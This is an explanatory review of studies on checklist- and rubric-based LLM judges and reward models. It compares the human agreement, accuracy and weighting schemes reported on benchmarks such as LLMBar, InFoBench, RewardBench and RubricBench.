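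Six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist, though small models gained only slightly from having one. No type of checklist was best for every judge. GPT-4o did worst with the checklists it had revised itself, which suggests that a bad checklist can be worse than none even for a fairly strong judge.

In direct scoring, none of the 48 combinations showed a significant difference. The two tasks also used different data, so this doesn't prove that checklists suit comparisons better than ratings. Annotators rarely dispute LLMBar's labels, while the InFoBench experts' ratings had a correlation of only 0.353 on the easy instructions and 0.519 on the hard ones. With 250 answers and ratings this noisy, a small improvement would be hard to detect.

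The pairwise result also says more about instruction following than about taste, which LLMBar's creators tried to keep out of their pairs.

### Reasonable questions that lower agreement

Furuhashi and colleagues next looked for individual checklist items that did harm, using only the smallest judge, Qwen2.5-7B. They sorted whole checklists by whether each one moved the judge's average verdict towards the human label or away from it. They then removed one item at a time and had the judge evaluate the answers again.

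Removing an item brought the judge closer to the human label for 42% of the LLMBar items and 41% of the InFoBench items in the unhelpful checklists. These percentages probably overstate how many items are harmful. Most removals in the pairwise task changed the average verdict by less than 0.1, or about one vote in ten. Repeated evaluations vary by that much, so an item with no effect would often appear slightly harmful. The researchers had also selected these checklists because the judge did badly with them, so a second evaluation would tend to look better even with the same checklist.

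When Furuhashi and colleagues read the items with the largest harmful effects, they found that over 85% were reasonable questions to ask about the answer. Of these, 77% matched criteria that people had written. They take this as a sign that human ratings are inconsistent and that evaluators need clearer criteria.

That may be part of the explanation, but a sensible-looking question can also require too much. In one InFoBench task, the user asked which programming language a line of code was written in. The human rating was 5, and Qwen2.5-7B also gave the answer a 5 without a checklist. The two checklist questions were whether the answer recognized `printf` as characteristic of C and the syntax as typical of C-style languages. With the checklist, the judge's score moved away from the human rating. An answer that only named the right language would satisfy the user but could fail both questions.

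### Splitting one score into several

Human experts had given InFoBench answers both an overall score from 1 to 5 and a yes or no for each requirement in the instruction. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score the same answers in both ways.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree as often as they disagree, and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau) / 2, so a tau of 0.5 corresponds to 75%.

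Agreement was 0.536 for GPT-4o's overall scores and 0.470 for Llama's. For their yes/no marks, it was 0.167 and 0.166 when the judge answered all the questions in a single prompt, and 0.464 and 0.445 when it answered each question in a separate prompt. In the single prompt, the judges leaned heavily towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues suspect a form of confirmation bias, where the first few answers influence the rest.

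These comparisons also use different human labels, because the researchers compared overall scores with the experts' overall scores and yes/no marks with the experts' yes/no marks. To see which method better predicts what people think of an answer as a whole, we should compare both with the experts' overall scores. Huynh and colleagues also report this comparison, using the share of requirements met as the checklist total.

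| Judge's method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Checklist, one question per prompt | 0.474 | 0.421 |
| Checklist, all questions in one prompt | 0.34 | 0.183 |

When the judge takes the questions one at a time, splitting the score still lowers agreement, but only by 0.05 or 0.06. With 250 answers, a gap that small could be due to chance. Adding three examples to the overall-score prompt raises agreement to 0.585 for GPT-4o and 0.578 for Llama, but these gains are not statistically significant either.

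Ranking the answers by the experts' own yes/no marks gave a tau of 0.534 against the experts' overall scores. GPT-4o's overall scores did equally well. So even a judge that marked every requirement exactly as the experts did would not have predicted their overall scores better than GPT-4o did without a checklist. The remaining disagreement between the marks and the overall scores comes from what the checklist covers and how the marks are added up, so better marking can't remove it.

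### Complex rubrics and strict totals

Huynh and colleagues suggest that whether splitting a rubric helps or hurts depends on the complexity of the original rubric and the rule for combining the parts.

In the experiments with school essays, one set of persuasive essays had a complicated overall rubric, with a six-point scale and descriptions of elaboration, organization, fluency and audience awareness at each level. On that set, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.437 for the overall score and slightly higher, between 0.452 and 0.497, for four of the five separate criteria. On two other sets with simpler rubrics, it agreed with people more on the overall score than on any single criterion. A judge seems to benefit from separate questions when the overall judgment requires weighing many things at once.

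But better marks on the separate criteria did not produce a better ranking of the persuasive essays. When Huynh and colleagues used GPT-4o's marks on those criteria to predict people's overall scores, agreement fell to 0.279. They counted one essay as better than another only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one, so an essay with much better ideas but slightly worse spelling would not win. The criteria came from a different dataset and included spelling and grammar, which the people who gave the overall scores were told to ignore. Huynh and colleagues chose this cautious rule because the two rubrics did not match, so the result is a lower bound on what the separate marks could predict.

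A strict rule can also worsen the verdicts of a much newer judge. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 decide whether 160 answers, already labeled by human annotators, were faithful to their source texts. An answer passed a checklist only if it passed every item.

| Instructions to the judge | Faithful answers passed | Unfaithful answers caught |
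|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 items | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 items | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 items | 41.2% | 95.0% |

Half of the answers were faithful, so overall accuracy is the average of the two columns. It was 84% without a checklist, 85% with three items and 68% with ten. Some of the extra items lowered accuracy, such as one that forbade any conclusion beyond what the source directly supports. Answering a question from several passages usually requires a little inference of this kind, which the annotators had accepted.

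When the judge read the same ten items as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful answers, so most of the loss came from the rule that every item must pass. Under this rule, if each of ten items wrongly fails 5% of good answers and these errors are independent, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of good answers pass.

Asking a model to improve the checklist can make it even stricter. In another task, where a judge graded security reports, Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed a handwritten checklist and added requirements the task had never mentioned, such as advice on fixing the problems. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Something similar might explain why GPT-4o did worst with self-refined checklists in the experiments by Furuhashi and colleagues.

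These were pass/fail labels rather than preferences. Such a strict rule would mainly produce ties when comparing two answers, because both would often fail.

### Weighting items by how well they separate answers

Adding up the marks avoids the worst effects of a strict rule, but it gives trivial and decisive items equal weight. Viswanathan and colleagues had a language model assign importance weights in advance. In *Check Your Work*, Cook and colleagues instead calculate the weights from the answers. Their method, discriminative variance weighting (DIVA), gives more weight to items that distinguish between the candidate answers to a prompt, so that trivial or redundant items don't dilute the score.

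A simple version of the idea would weight each yes/no item by the variance of its marks, which is p × (1 − p) if a share p of the answers pass. Suppose a model writes eight drafts of the email that turns down a meeting. All eight decline the meeting, so that item gets a weight of zero. Seven suggest another date, for a weight of 0.11, and four have a friendly tone, for a weight of 0.25.

This weighting focuses the score on real differences between the drafts, but it can give important items too little weight. Tone now counts more than twice as much as suggesting another date, although the user asked for the date and not the tone. An item that only one draft fails gets little weight even if the failure is serious.

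Cook and colleagues report that training with DIVA improved Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 11.8%, more than holistic reward models or earlier checklist methods did. AlpacaEval is the benchmark on which the checklists of Viswanathan and colleagues fell furthest behind Skywork-27B. Models also revised their answers more successfully using their checklist results than using free-form criticism.

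This is a training result, and variance weighting may help less with prediction. With only two answers and yes/no marks, the simple version predicts the same winner as an unweighted sum. Items that both answers pass or both fail don't affect which total is higher, and the items that separate the answers all have the same variance. The weights can change the predicted winner only if they are calculated from a larger pool of answers.

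Variance also can't show whether two items measure the same thing. If a checklist has three questions about politeness, all three may separate the answers well, so politeness counts three times. *MatrixReward* (2026) therefore combines the variation in an item's marks with a measure of how little those marks correlate with the marks on other items. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with the kind of statistical model exam designers use, which estimates one underlying quality from the whole pattern of passes and failures.

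### Better criteria on human votes

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested correlation-aware weights on real human preferences. They start from a formula for how reliable a set of criteria can be. Suppose there are m equally informative criteria, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The upper limit on the chance of a wrong verdict then depends on

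m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

which we can read as the number of independent criteria that the list is worth. With a correlation of 0.3, seven criteria are worth 2.5 independent ones, and 20 are worth only 3.0. Adding more criteria helps little unless they measure something new.

The method first has a model write criteria after seeing eight sample answers, four by GPT-4o and four by Gemini 2.5 Pro. If more than two samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. It drops criteria that overlap with others or that favor an answer by a small Llama model over one by GPT-4o. The average list grows from about seven criteria to 20. The final step uses no human labels and weights the criteria so that correlated groups don't count too much.

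The tests used two sets of answer pairs. PPE has about 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for one. JudgeBench has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, with one correct and one incorrect answer in each pair. The same model wrote the criteria and judged the answers.

| Criteria | GPT-4o, PPE | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench |
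|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 55.6 | 66.9 | 57.4 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 55.2 | 42.9 | 56.7 | 41.5 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 64.7 | 66.8 | 65.9 | 56.0 |
| Refined, equal weights | 71.2 | 70.0 | 68.2 | 61.1 |
| Refined, weights from a language model | 72.6 | 72.4 | 69.7 | 63.5 |
| Refined, correlation-aware weights | 73.7 | 73.3 | 70.9 | 64.8 |

Ordinary checklists made both judges worse at predicting the human votes. Lists written from the prompt alone lowered their scores by 10 to 12 points, and lists written after seeing sample answers lowered them by 1 to 2. Only the refined lists helped, by 4 to 7 points for GPT-4o and 1 to 4 for Llama. With equal weights, GPT-4o's refined lists beat the lists written after seeing sample answers by 6.5 points, and the correlation-aware weights added another 2.5. For Llama, the better criteria added 2.3 points and the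 weights added 2.7.

Ties may explain part of the drop in accuracy with the prompt-only lists. An answer wins only if its total is strictly higher, so if the researchers counted ties as errors, a coarse list of yes/no items would lose many points of accuracy to ties. This would also explain how accuracy on JudgeBench could fall below 50%.

Part of the gain from refinement comes from another model's answers. GPT-4o's JudgeBench accuracy was 62.3% when it refined its criteria using only its own sample answers and 73.3% when the samples also included Gemini's. A criterion based on a stronger model's answer can give the judge information about the correct solution. In Zhou and Tan's small RewardBench test, where a strong model wrote the checklist, sampled answers brought no such benefit.

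### Which judgments benefit

Human votes are a harder case for checklists than instruction following, and the difference shows up within a single judge. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 "decision models", which answer yes/no or multiple-choice questions with probabilities and write no text. In the checklist version, the model answered six general questions about each response and three to six that Claude Haiku 5.5 had written for the prompt. (Criteria written for one prompt can also do more for a judge than general ones, as *RubricRAG* (2026) found with lists written by people.)

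Checklists helped Kev-4B, a small decision model, find the answer that followed the instruction, raising its accuracy on LLMBar from 71.8% to 81.1%. They did not help it predict which answer people preferred. On 313 MT-Bench pairs with human votes, accuracy fell by 1.9 points, which was not significant. The correlation with human ratings of helpfulness also fell slightly, from 0.315 to 0.288.

The benefit of a checklist also depends on the strength of the judge. Checklists improved LLMBar accuracy by 8 to 17 points for four of the weaker models. With one exception, the five strongest models showed no significant gain on any benchmark. The most accurate model, DReX-Max, scored 88.3% on LLMBar without a checklist and 87.8% with one. Subramanian concludes that checklists make up for weaker models' difficulty in comparing answers but add little for strong ones.

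However, this experiment changed two things at once, because the models compared the answers side by side without a checklist but scored each answer separately with a checklist. The order of the answers often sways weaker models. Kev-4B changed its verdict on 38.6% of JudgeBench pairs when the order was reversed, compared with 7.7% to 12.9% for the strongest models. Scoring answers separately removes this problem with or without a good checklist. The six general questions alone produced almost all of Kev-4B's gain on LLMBar.

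When Furuhashi and colleagues tested selective use of checklists, GPT-4o showed significant differences with all six kinds of list, while two models with 8 billion parameters showed none. These results don't fit a simple rule that weak judges benefit and strong ones don't. A strong judge may gain from a checklist on the few pairs where it is uncertain, but lose some of that gain if it must also use one on pairs it already judges well.

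Inconsistent verdicts are therefore a useful sign that a checklist might help, but making a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editor model rewrote the criteria on which a panel of five judges disagreed most. The judges then agreed more with each other on SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, but no more with people than before.

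A judge's verdicts can split because it sometimes overlooks a requirement, which a checklist can fix, or because the quality of the answer is a matter of opinion. In the InFoBench experiment by Huynh and colleagues, GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.792 with the human scores when all three experts gave the same rating, 0.559 when two did and 0.220 when all three differed. When all three differed, there was no shared preference for a checklist to recover.

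## Fixed criteria against criteria written for each prompt

Most of the checklists described so far each apply to a single prompt. A checklist can also put the same questions to every answer, such as whether it is accurate and clear. Developers then don't have to write new criteria for each prompt, and they can use past human choices to work out how much each criterion should count. *LMUNIT* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using one scoring model, LMUnit. A later revision of the paper added results up to September 2025.

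### A reward model that reads the criterion

LMUnit takes a prompt, an answer and one criterion, and scores how well the answer meets the criterion. Each criterion is called a *unit test*, after the automatic checks programmers write for their code. With one broad criterion, such as "Is the response helpful?", LMUnit works much like a scalar reward model. With several criteria, it works as a checklist judge trained on human labels.

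The researchers started from Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The largest part of the training data was 50,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, a public dataset with ratings of each answer on five qualities. Much of the rest was synthetic, including answers that a language model wrote to meet a given criterion to different degrees.

LMUnit assigns a probability to each whole-number score from 0 to 6. Its output is the *expected score*, the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities:

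expected score = sum of k × P(k), for k from 0 to 6

Suppose LMUnit gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, for an expected score of 4.4. Another answer has an 80% chance of a 4 and a 20% chance of a 5, for 4.2. The most likely score is 4 for both, so the two answers would tie if the model reported only that score. When the 70-billion-parameter model wrote out a single score instead of using an expected score, its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 91.6% to 70.2%, and ties probably explain much of the drop.

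Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

- The text loss is −log P(correct token), added up over the score and any written reasons. It trains the model to write the right score.
- The rating loss is (human or synthetic rating − expected score)².
- The preference loss is −log sigmoid(expected score of preferred − expected score of rejected), the same formula that scalar reward models use. For a tie, it is the squared difference between the two scores.

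The preference loss made little difference. On RewardBench, the large model scored 90.0% with the text loss alone, 91.0% with the rating loss added and 91.6% with all three. The small model's accuracy hardly changed. A version of the large model trained only on HelpSteer2 ratings scored 91.3%, so ratings seem to carry most of the same information. The other data helped more on benchmarks with detailed criteria.

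When the model wrote an explanation before scoring, its RewardBench accuracy fell to 83.8%, or to 85.4% with extra training on good and bad explanations. The main results therefore use scores produced without explanations.

### Learning how much each criterion should count

The eight fixed criteria cover helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, clarity, completeness, brevity, interest and ethics. On RewardBench, the large model scored 91.56% with one overall question about helpfulness, 90.54% with the eight criteria weighted equally, and 93.45% with learned weights for the eight criteria.

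The researchers set the weights using Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose what to try next. They ran it for 200 rounds to find weights between 0 and 1 that ranked the most pairs correctly. Each of RewardBench's four sections got its own set of weights.

The researchers searched for the weights using half of RewardBench, which they compare to tuning a model on its test set, so they also tested the weights on the other half. The table gives the percentage of these held-out pairs that LMUnit ranked correctly, including with criteria that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for each prompt.

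| Criteria | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed question | 96.1 | 86.0 | 92.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Eight fixed, equal weights | 97.2 | 79.9 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 91.0 |
| Eight fixed, one set of learned weights | 95.6 | 84.3 | 93.2 | 95.7 | 92.2 |
| Eight fixed, learned weights for each section | 97.8 | 86.5 | 93.5 | 95.8 | 93.4 |
| One prompt-specific | 92.8 | 78.6 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 84.8 |
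| Eight prompt-specific, equal weights | 92.8 | 67.6 | 84.6 | 82.1 | 81.8 |
| Eight prompt-specific, earlier ones count more | 93.9 | 72.9 | 84.9 | 81.4 | 83.3 |

The gain persists on new pairs, but it is small and depends on knowing which section a pair comes from. A single set of learned weights beat the one overall question by only 0.6 points. Separate weights for each section beat it by 1.8 points, and more than half of that lead came from Reasoning, where the preferred answer is the correct one. The search presumably gave accuracy a high weight there.

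Both halves also share RewardBench's way of labeling answers, so the check can't show that the weights match people's preferences elsewhere. The researchers do not expect the weights to carry over to other datasets. On LFQA, a set of experts' preferences between long answers, the eight criteria scored 74.6% with equal weights and 76.5% with weights learned on half of the set. The single overall question scored 76.2%, so splitting it into eight criteria barely improved the score even with learned weights.

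### Prompt-specific criteria on harder pairs

With equal weights, the criteria written for each prompt scored 9 points lower than the fixed ones. The gap was 4 points on Chat, 9 on Safety, 11 on Reasoning and 12 on Chat Hard, where many pairs contain an answer designed to mislead a judge.

Using more criteria lowered accuracy on Chat Hard. With prompt-specific criteria, accuracy fell from 78.6% using only the first criterion to 67.6% using all eight. With fixed criteria, it fell less, from 86.0% to 79.9%. A likely reason is that misleading answers are often well written. If a user asks for three synonyms and gets three clearly explained antonyms, the answer fails the criterion that matters but may score well on clarity, detail and tone. When all criteria are weighted equally, those scores can outweigh the failure.

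Marking errors are probably not the main problem. On 190 finance and engineering questions, each with about five criteria that experts had validated, the same model's pass/fail marks matched the experts' 93.6% of the time. But the fixed criteria had an advantage, because the researchers included a set of general criteria when they generated the synthetic training data.

### Missing, irrelevant and badly weighted criteria

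Newer judges have similar trouble. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave judges either criteria written for each prompt or one fixed guide for each domain, such as maths or safety. The guide is more than a list of criteria, because it also explains how to compare answers and what to prioritize. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2, excluding the ties subset. Qwen3-8B wrote its own prompt-specific criteria.

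| Guidance | Factuality | Focus | Maths | Precise instructions | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 74.4 | 59.0 | 30.0 | 69.6 | 57.0 |
| Criteria for each prompt | 45.3 | 74.0 | 58.1 | 34.7 | 41.1 | 50.6 |
| Simple guide for each domain | 54.2 | 73.3 | 63.1 | 33.3 | 90.7 | 62.9 |
| Best guide found by search | 64.3 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 42.8 | 93.3 | 70.5 |

Most of the drop in accuracy with prompt-specific criteria was on Safety, which was also the checklist's weakest section in the RewardBench test by Viswanathan and colleagues. Without Safety, the average falls only from 53.9 to 53.0. The prompt-specific criteria improved accuracy on precise instructions, and the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved even more there, from 45.0% to 56.7%. Its overall accuracy barely changed because it became less accurate on Factuality and Safety.

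A language model wrote and revised the best guides using 100 labeled cases from each domain, and the researchers kept the version that did best on those cases. A fixed guide can also be wrong for the prompt. Qwen3-8B was about 11 points less accurate on the Factuality questions when it used the guide for the Focus domain than when it used no guide.

To see why the prompt-specific criteria failed, Yue and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash sort 1,000 of the judge's errors. It attributed 34.2% to missing criteria and 24.1% to criteria that were misaligned or too rigid.

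Some omissions are hard to avoid when the writer sees only the prompt. If two answers differ because one contains a false date, a list written in advance is unlikely to mention that date. In other cases the writer thinks of the right criterion but leaves it off the final list. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) separates these two failures and concludes that ranking the criteria is a bigger limit than generating them.

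Irrelevant or overly strict criteria can raise the wrong answer's score. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a paper on medical benchmarks, calls a criterion "misaligned/rigid" if it grades the wrong objective, rests on a false assumption or requires more than the prompt did.

Weights could limit the harm, but they are hard to set for a criterion that applies to only one prompt. Developers can check a fixed criterion such as accuracy against thousands of human choices, but they have no such data for whether a Rome itinerary avoids museums. LMUnit made each criterion count 80% as much as the one before it, which raised average accuracy from 81.8% to 83.3%. This suggests that Claude tended to list more useful criteria first.

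People can also get weights wrong. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave less essential criteria more weight than more essential ones. GPT-5.5, acting as a panel of experts, judged which criteria were essential, so some of the 10 may reflect the model's mistakes rather than the rubric writers'.

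Prompt-specific criteria can still beat general ones, as those written by people did in *RubricRAG*. The model-written criteria there were mostly sensible but often generic and vague, and they improved when the model first saw criteria for similar prompts. Shen and colleagues turned a loss into a gain by refining the criteria with sample answers. The problem seems to be that current models don't write criteria well enough from a prompt alone.

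### LMUnit on RewardBench 2

In the September 2025 comparison on RewardBench 2, an LMUnit model built on Qwen2.5-72B ranked first with 82.1%. It used a different question for each of the six subsets, such as "Does the response arrive at the correct solution?" for maths. Each question reflects what its subset's labels measure, and that information isn't available when judging ordinary user requests. With one helpfulness question for all six subsets, the model scored 78.1%, slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 77.2% and the best scalar reward model in the table at 76.7%.

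The tailored questions helped Claude Opus 4 less, raising its overall score from 76.5% to 77.5%. Its Safety score fell from 89.5% to 73.8% when the question was "Is the response safe?", possibly because several of the four answers were safe and the question gave the judge no basis for choosing the best one.

The table omits some stronger scalar reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (July 2025) reports 84.1% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 86.5% for another version. *Skill-RM* (2026) also lists the 8-billion-parameter model at 84.1%, compared with 64.9% for GPT-4o as a prompted judge. LMUnit's ranking therefore doesn't show that adding criteria makes a reward model more accurate. A fairer test would be to train a scalar reward model on the same data as LMUnit, which the researchers did not do.

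### What annotators choose after answering criteria

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested whether criteria help people. In one study, 16 researchers and engineers compared LMUnit with an ordinary language-model judge in their own work. With LMUnit they identified an average of 10.8 attributes of the answers and 7.4 types of error, compared with 4.2 and 3.2 with the other judge. All 16 favored LMUnit. Some of this increase is to be expected, since a list of criteria gives people attributes to report. Finding more errors is useful for development, but the number found doesn't measure how well a judge predicts preferences.

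The second study measured agreement between people. Fifteen experienced annotators in three groups compared answers to 20 queries. The first group just picked the answer they preferred. The second group first assessed each answer against a written five-point specification of quality. The third group first assessed the answers against 4 to 8 criteria that four experienced annotators had written for each query. These criteria covered whether the answers were accurate and supported by the retrieved documents.

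| Condition | Agreement | Kappa | Queries with a unanimous choice | Queries with high disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 71% | 0.04 | 3 | 12 |
| Written specification | 80% | 0.32 | 7 | 7 |
| Criteria answered first | 86% | 0.52 | 11 | 5 |

Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The counts in the table fit groups of five annotators, with "agreement" meaning the average share who chose the more popular answer. Five people flipping coins would average 69% on that measure, which would explain why 71% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.04. Two annotators from the same group agreed about 54% of the time under free choice, 67% with the specification and 77% with criteria.

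The usual measure of agreement is how often two people make the same judgment. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts agreed on 71.4% of pairwise judgments, with a kappa of 0.43. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, and after that correction, similar percentages can reflect very different levels of agreement.

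After checking the answers against the criteria, annotators chose the one that met more of them 89% of the time. One interpretation is that criteria remove noise. Checking long answers against source documents is tedious, and people who care about accuracy may notice different mistakes. If everyone uses the criteria to check the same facts, their choices should become more consistent and closer to what they would choose after careful thought.

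Alternatively, criteria may change what people prefer, or at least what they think the task requires. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement was 73.9% (kappa 0.20) when people gave their personal view, 72.5% (kappa 0.15) when they had only a short definition of hate speech, and 93.7% (kappa 0.78) when they followed detailed guidelines. The researchers attribute the higher agreement to people applying the belief in the guidelines instead of their own. Such labels are useful for enforcing a content policy, but they give little evidence of what people would choose by themselves.

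Criteria can also steer people towards the wrong answer. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators judged 100 pairs. They matched the benchmark's labels 92.0% of the time with human-written criteria and 61.0% of the time with criteria written by Gemini. The study had no condition without criteria, so it can't show whether the human-written ones improved on the annotators' own judgment, but the 31-point gap shows how much criteria can affect people's choices.

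*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who collect preferences often leave the criteria unstated and expect the reward model to learn them from the choices. If annotators instead answer a checklist before choosing, a judge using the same checklist has an advantage over a reward model. In the LMUnit study, a judge whose marks were identical to the annotators' would have predicted about 89% of their choices. A reward model trained on choices made without a checklist could do worse on those labels even if it were better at predicting choices made without one.

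The LMUnit study can't settle which interpretation is right because it doesn't report whether the three groups favored the same answers. Even that comparison would be difficult with so few annotators, since the free-choice group was closely divided on 12 of the 20 queries. It would help to show people the completed criteria after they had chosen freely and let them change their minds. People who switch after learning that their favorite answer contains a false claim have probably corrected an oversight, but those who switch only because the list rewards brevity may be following the list rather than their own taste.

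## RubricBench, where scalar reward models score near chance

*RubricBench*, released in March 2026, tests how much better judges do with human-written checklists than with their own, using 1,147 preference pairs. With the human-written checklists, the best judge ranked 85.3% of the pairs correctly. Judges that wrote their own checklists reached about 60% at most, and three scalar reward models scored between 47.1% and 50.3%, no better than chance.

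The RubricBench result looks worse for scalar reward models than any other, but the researchers deliberately chose misleading pairs of answers, and all three scalar reward models date from 2024.

### Hard pairs and human checklists

The pairs come from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2. A little over a third are ordinary chat, and nearly half are coding or science and maths questions. The rest test instruction following and safety. Most pairs in the source datasets are easy, so the researchers kept only those that were difficult in at least one of three ways:

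- The instruction has several requirements, some of them unstated. Explaining blockchain to grandparents, for example, means avoiding jargon.
- The rejected answer looks better than the preferred one. It is at least 1.5 times as long, has better formatting, or sounds more confident or professional.
- Judge models reason badly about the pair. The researchers had several models write out their evaluations and looked for at least two kinds of error, such as invented steps or forgotten instructions.

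Two annotators then independently wrote a checklist for each instruction, without seeing the answers. Each list had 2 to 10 yes/no questions, usually 4 to 6. The annotators included unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. A senior reviewer merged the two versions, keeping the criteria the annotators agreed on and removing subjective or inessential ones.

The annotators had the same information as a model that writes a checklist from the prompt. Their one small advantage was that the researchers spot-checked finished lists against other models' answers to make sure the criteria could separate good answers from bad.

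### Scores for each kind of method

The table gives the lowest and highest percentage of pairs that methods of each kind ranked correctly.

| Kind of method | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 47.1 (Tulu 3, 8B) | 50.3 (ArmoRM, 8B) |
| Reward models that write out reasons | 44.6 (RM-R1, 32B) | 50.7 (Nemotron-GenRM, 49B) |
| Holistic judges | 38.8 (DeepSeek-v3.2) | 57.3 (Gemini-3-Pro) |
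| Judges with self-generated checklists | 45.2 (GPT-4o-mini) | 60.4 (Gemini-3-Pro) |
| Judges with human-written checklists | 73.4 (GPT-4o-mini) | 85.3 (Gemini-3-Flash) |

The third scalar reward model, InternLM2-20B, scored 47.3%. Guessing on 1,147 pairs would usually give a score between 47% and 53%, so none of the three did clearly better or worse than chance.

Some of the holistic judges did much worse than chance. DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the wrong answer in 61% of all pairs and in nearly three quarters of the chat pairs. Reversing its verdicts would have given 61% accuracy, higher than any scalar reward model in the test. Guessing would score about 50%, so DeepSeek's 39% suggests that it was responding to a feature associated with the worse answers, such as length or formatting.

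### Changing only the source of the checklist

RubricBench tested seven judges under three conditions that differed only in whether the judge had a checklist and who had written it.

| Judge | No checklist | Self-generated | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
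| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Every judge scored 22 to 28 points higher with human-written checklists than with its own. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge with either kind of checklist, scored 13 points higher with the human lists than Gemini-3-Pro did with its own. The procedure for applying a human list mattered much less. Gemini-3-Flash scored between 80.6% and 85.3% with three procedures.

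Self-generated checklists helped far less, adding between 1.6 and 6.5 points for six of the seven judges. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points, but it started 11 points below chance, so much of that gain may come from the checklist making it rely less on whatever had led to its wrong choices.

On a set of 100 pairs, people matched 92% of the labels using human-written criteria and 61% using Gemini's criteria. Gemini matched 83% and 54%. Using a person instead of Gemini as the judge therefore added 7 to 9 percentage points, while using human-written criteria instead of Gemini's added about 30. This is good evidence that the main problem is the criteria rather than the judge's ability to apply them, though the exact figures are uncertain with only two annotators and 100 pairs.

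Using more computation to generate criteria did not improve accuracy. Increasing the number of sampled rubrics from 4 to 32 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, and left Gemini-3-Flash's at about 57%. Having the model revise its checklist repeatedly made almost no difference. Adding more human-written criteria did help, raising Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy from 75.4% with two items chosen at random from the human lists to 85.3% with up to eight.

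Human checklists are impractical as a substitute for a reward model because each prompt required two annotators and a reviewer. For a single pair of answers, asking one of these people which is better would be quicker. The effort makes more sense when developers score many answers to the same prompt, as they do in training.

### What the generated checklists got wrong

RubricBench evaluated five published methods of writing checklists by having a language model match each generated criterion against the human list for the same prompt. The generated lists recovered between 26% (TICK) and 54% (CheckEval) of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated items matched no human criterion.

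The paper calls the share of unmatched items the "hallucination rate". The term makes these items sound worse than they are, because a generated item counted as a match only if essentially the same answers would satisfy both it and the human item. For example, a question about whether an explanation is detailed would not match a question about whether it mentions a particular concept. Human checkers agreed with the matching model on 79% of a sample of 200 items.

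Many unmatched items were probably reasonable questions, since far fewer items were irrelevant than unmatched. In a separate analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each item was to what the user wanted. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9% of generated items and 10.1% of human-written ones. Generated items were also more often extremely rigid, for example by requiring exact wording (12.8% compared with 7.7%), but both differences are modest.

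The low scores are more puzzling given the experiment with randomly chosen human criteria, in which Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with only two criteria. It scored 58.1% with the full list from OpenRubrics, a method that wrote about 15 items per prompt and recovered 47.5% of the human criteria. Since most human lists had 4 to 6 items, a typical OpenRubrics list must have contained two or three of them.

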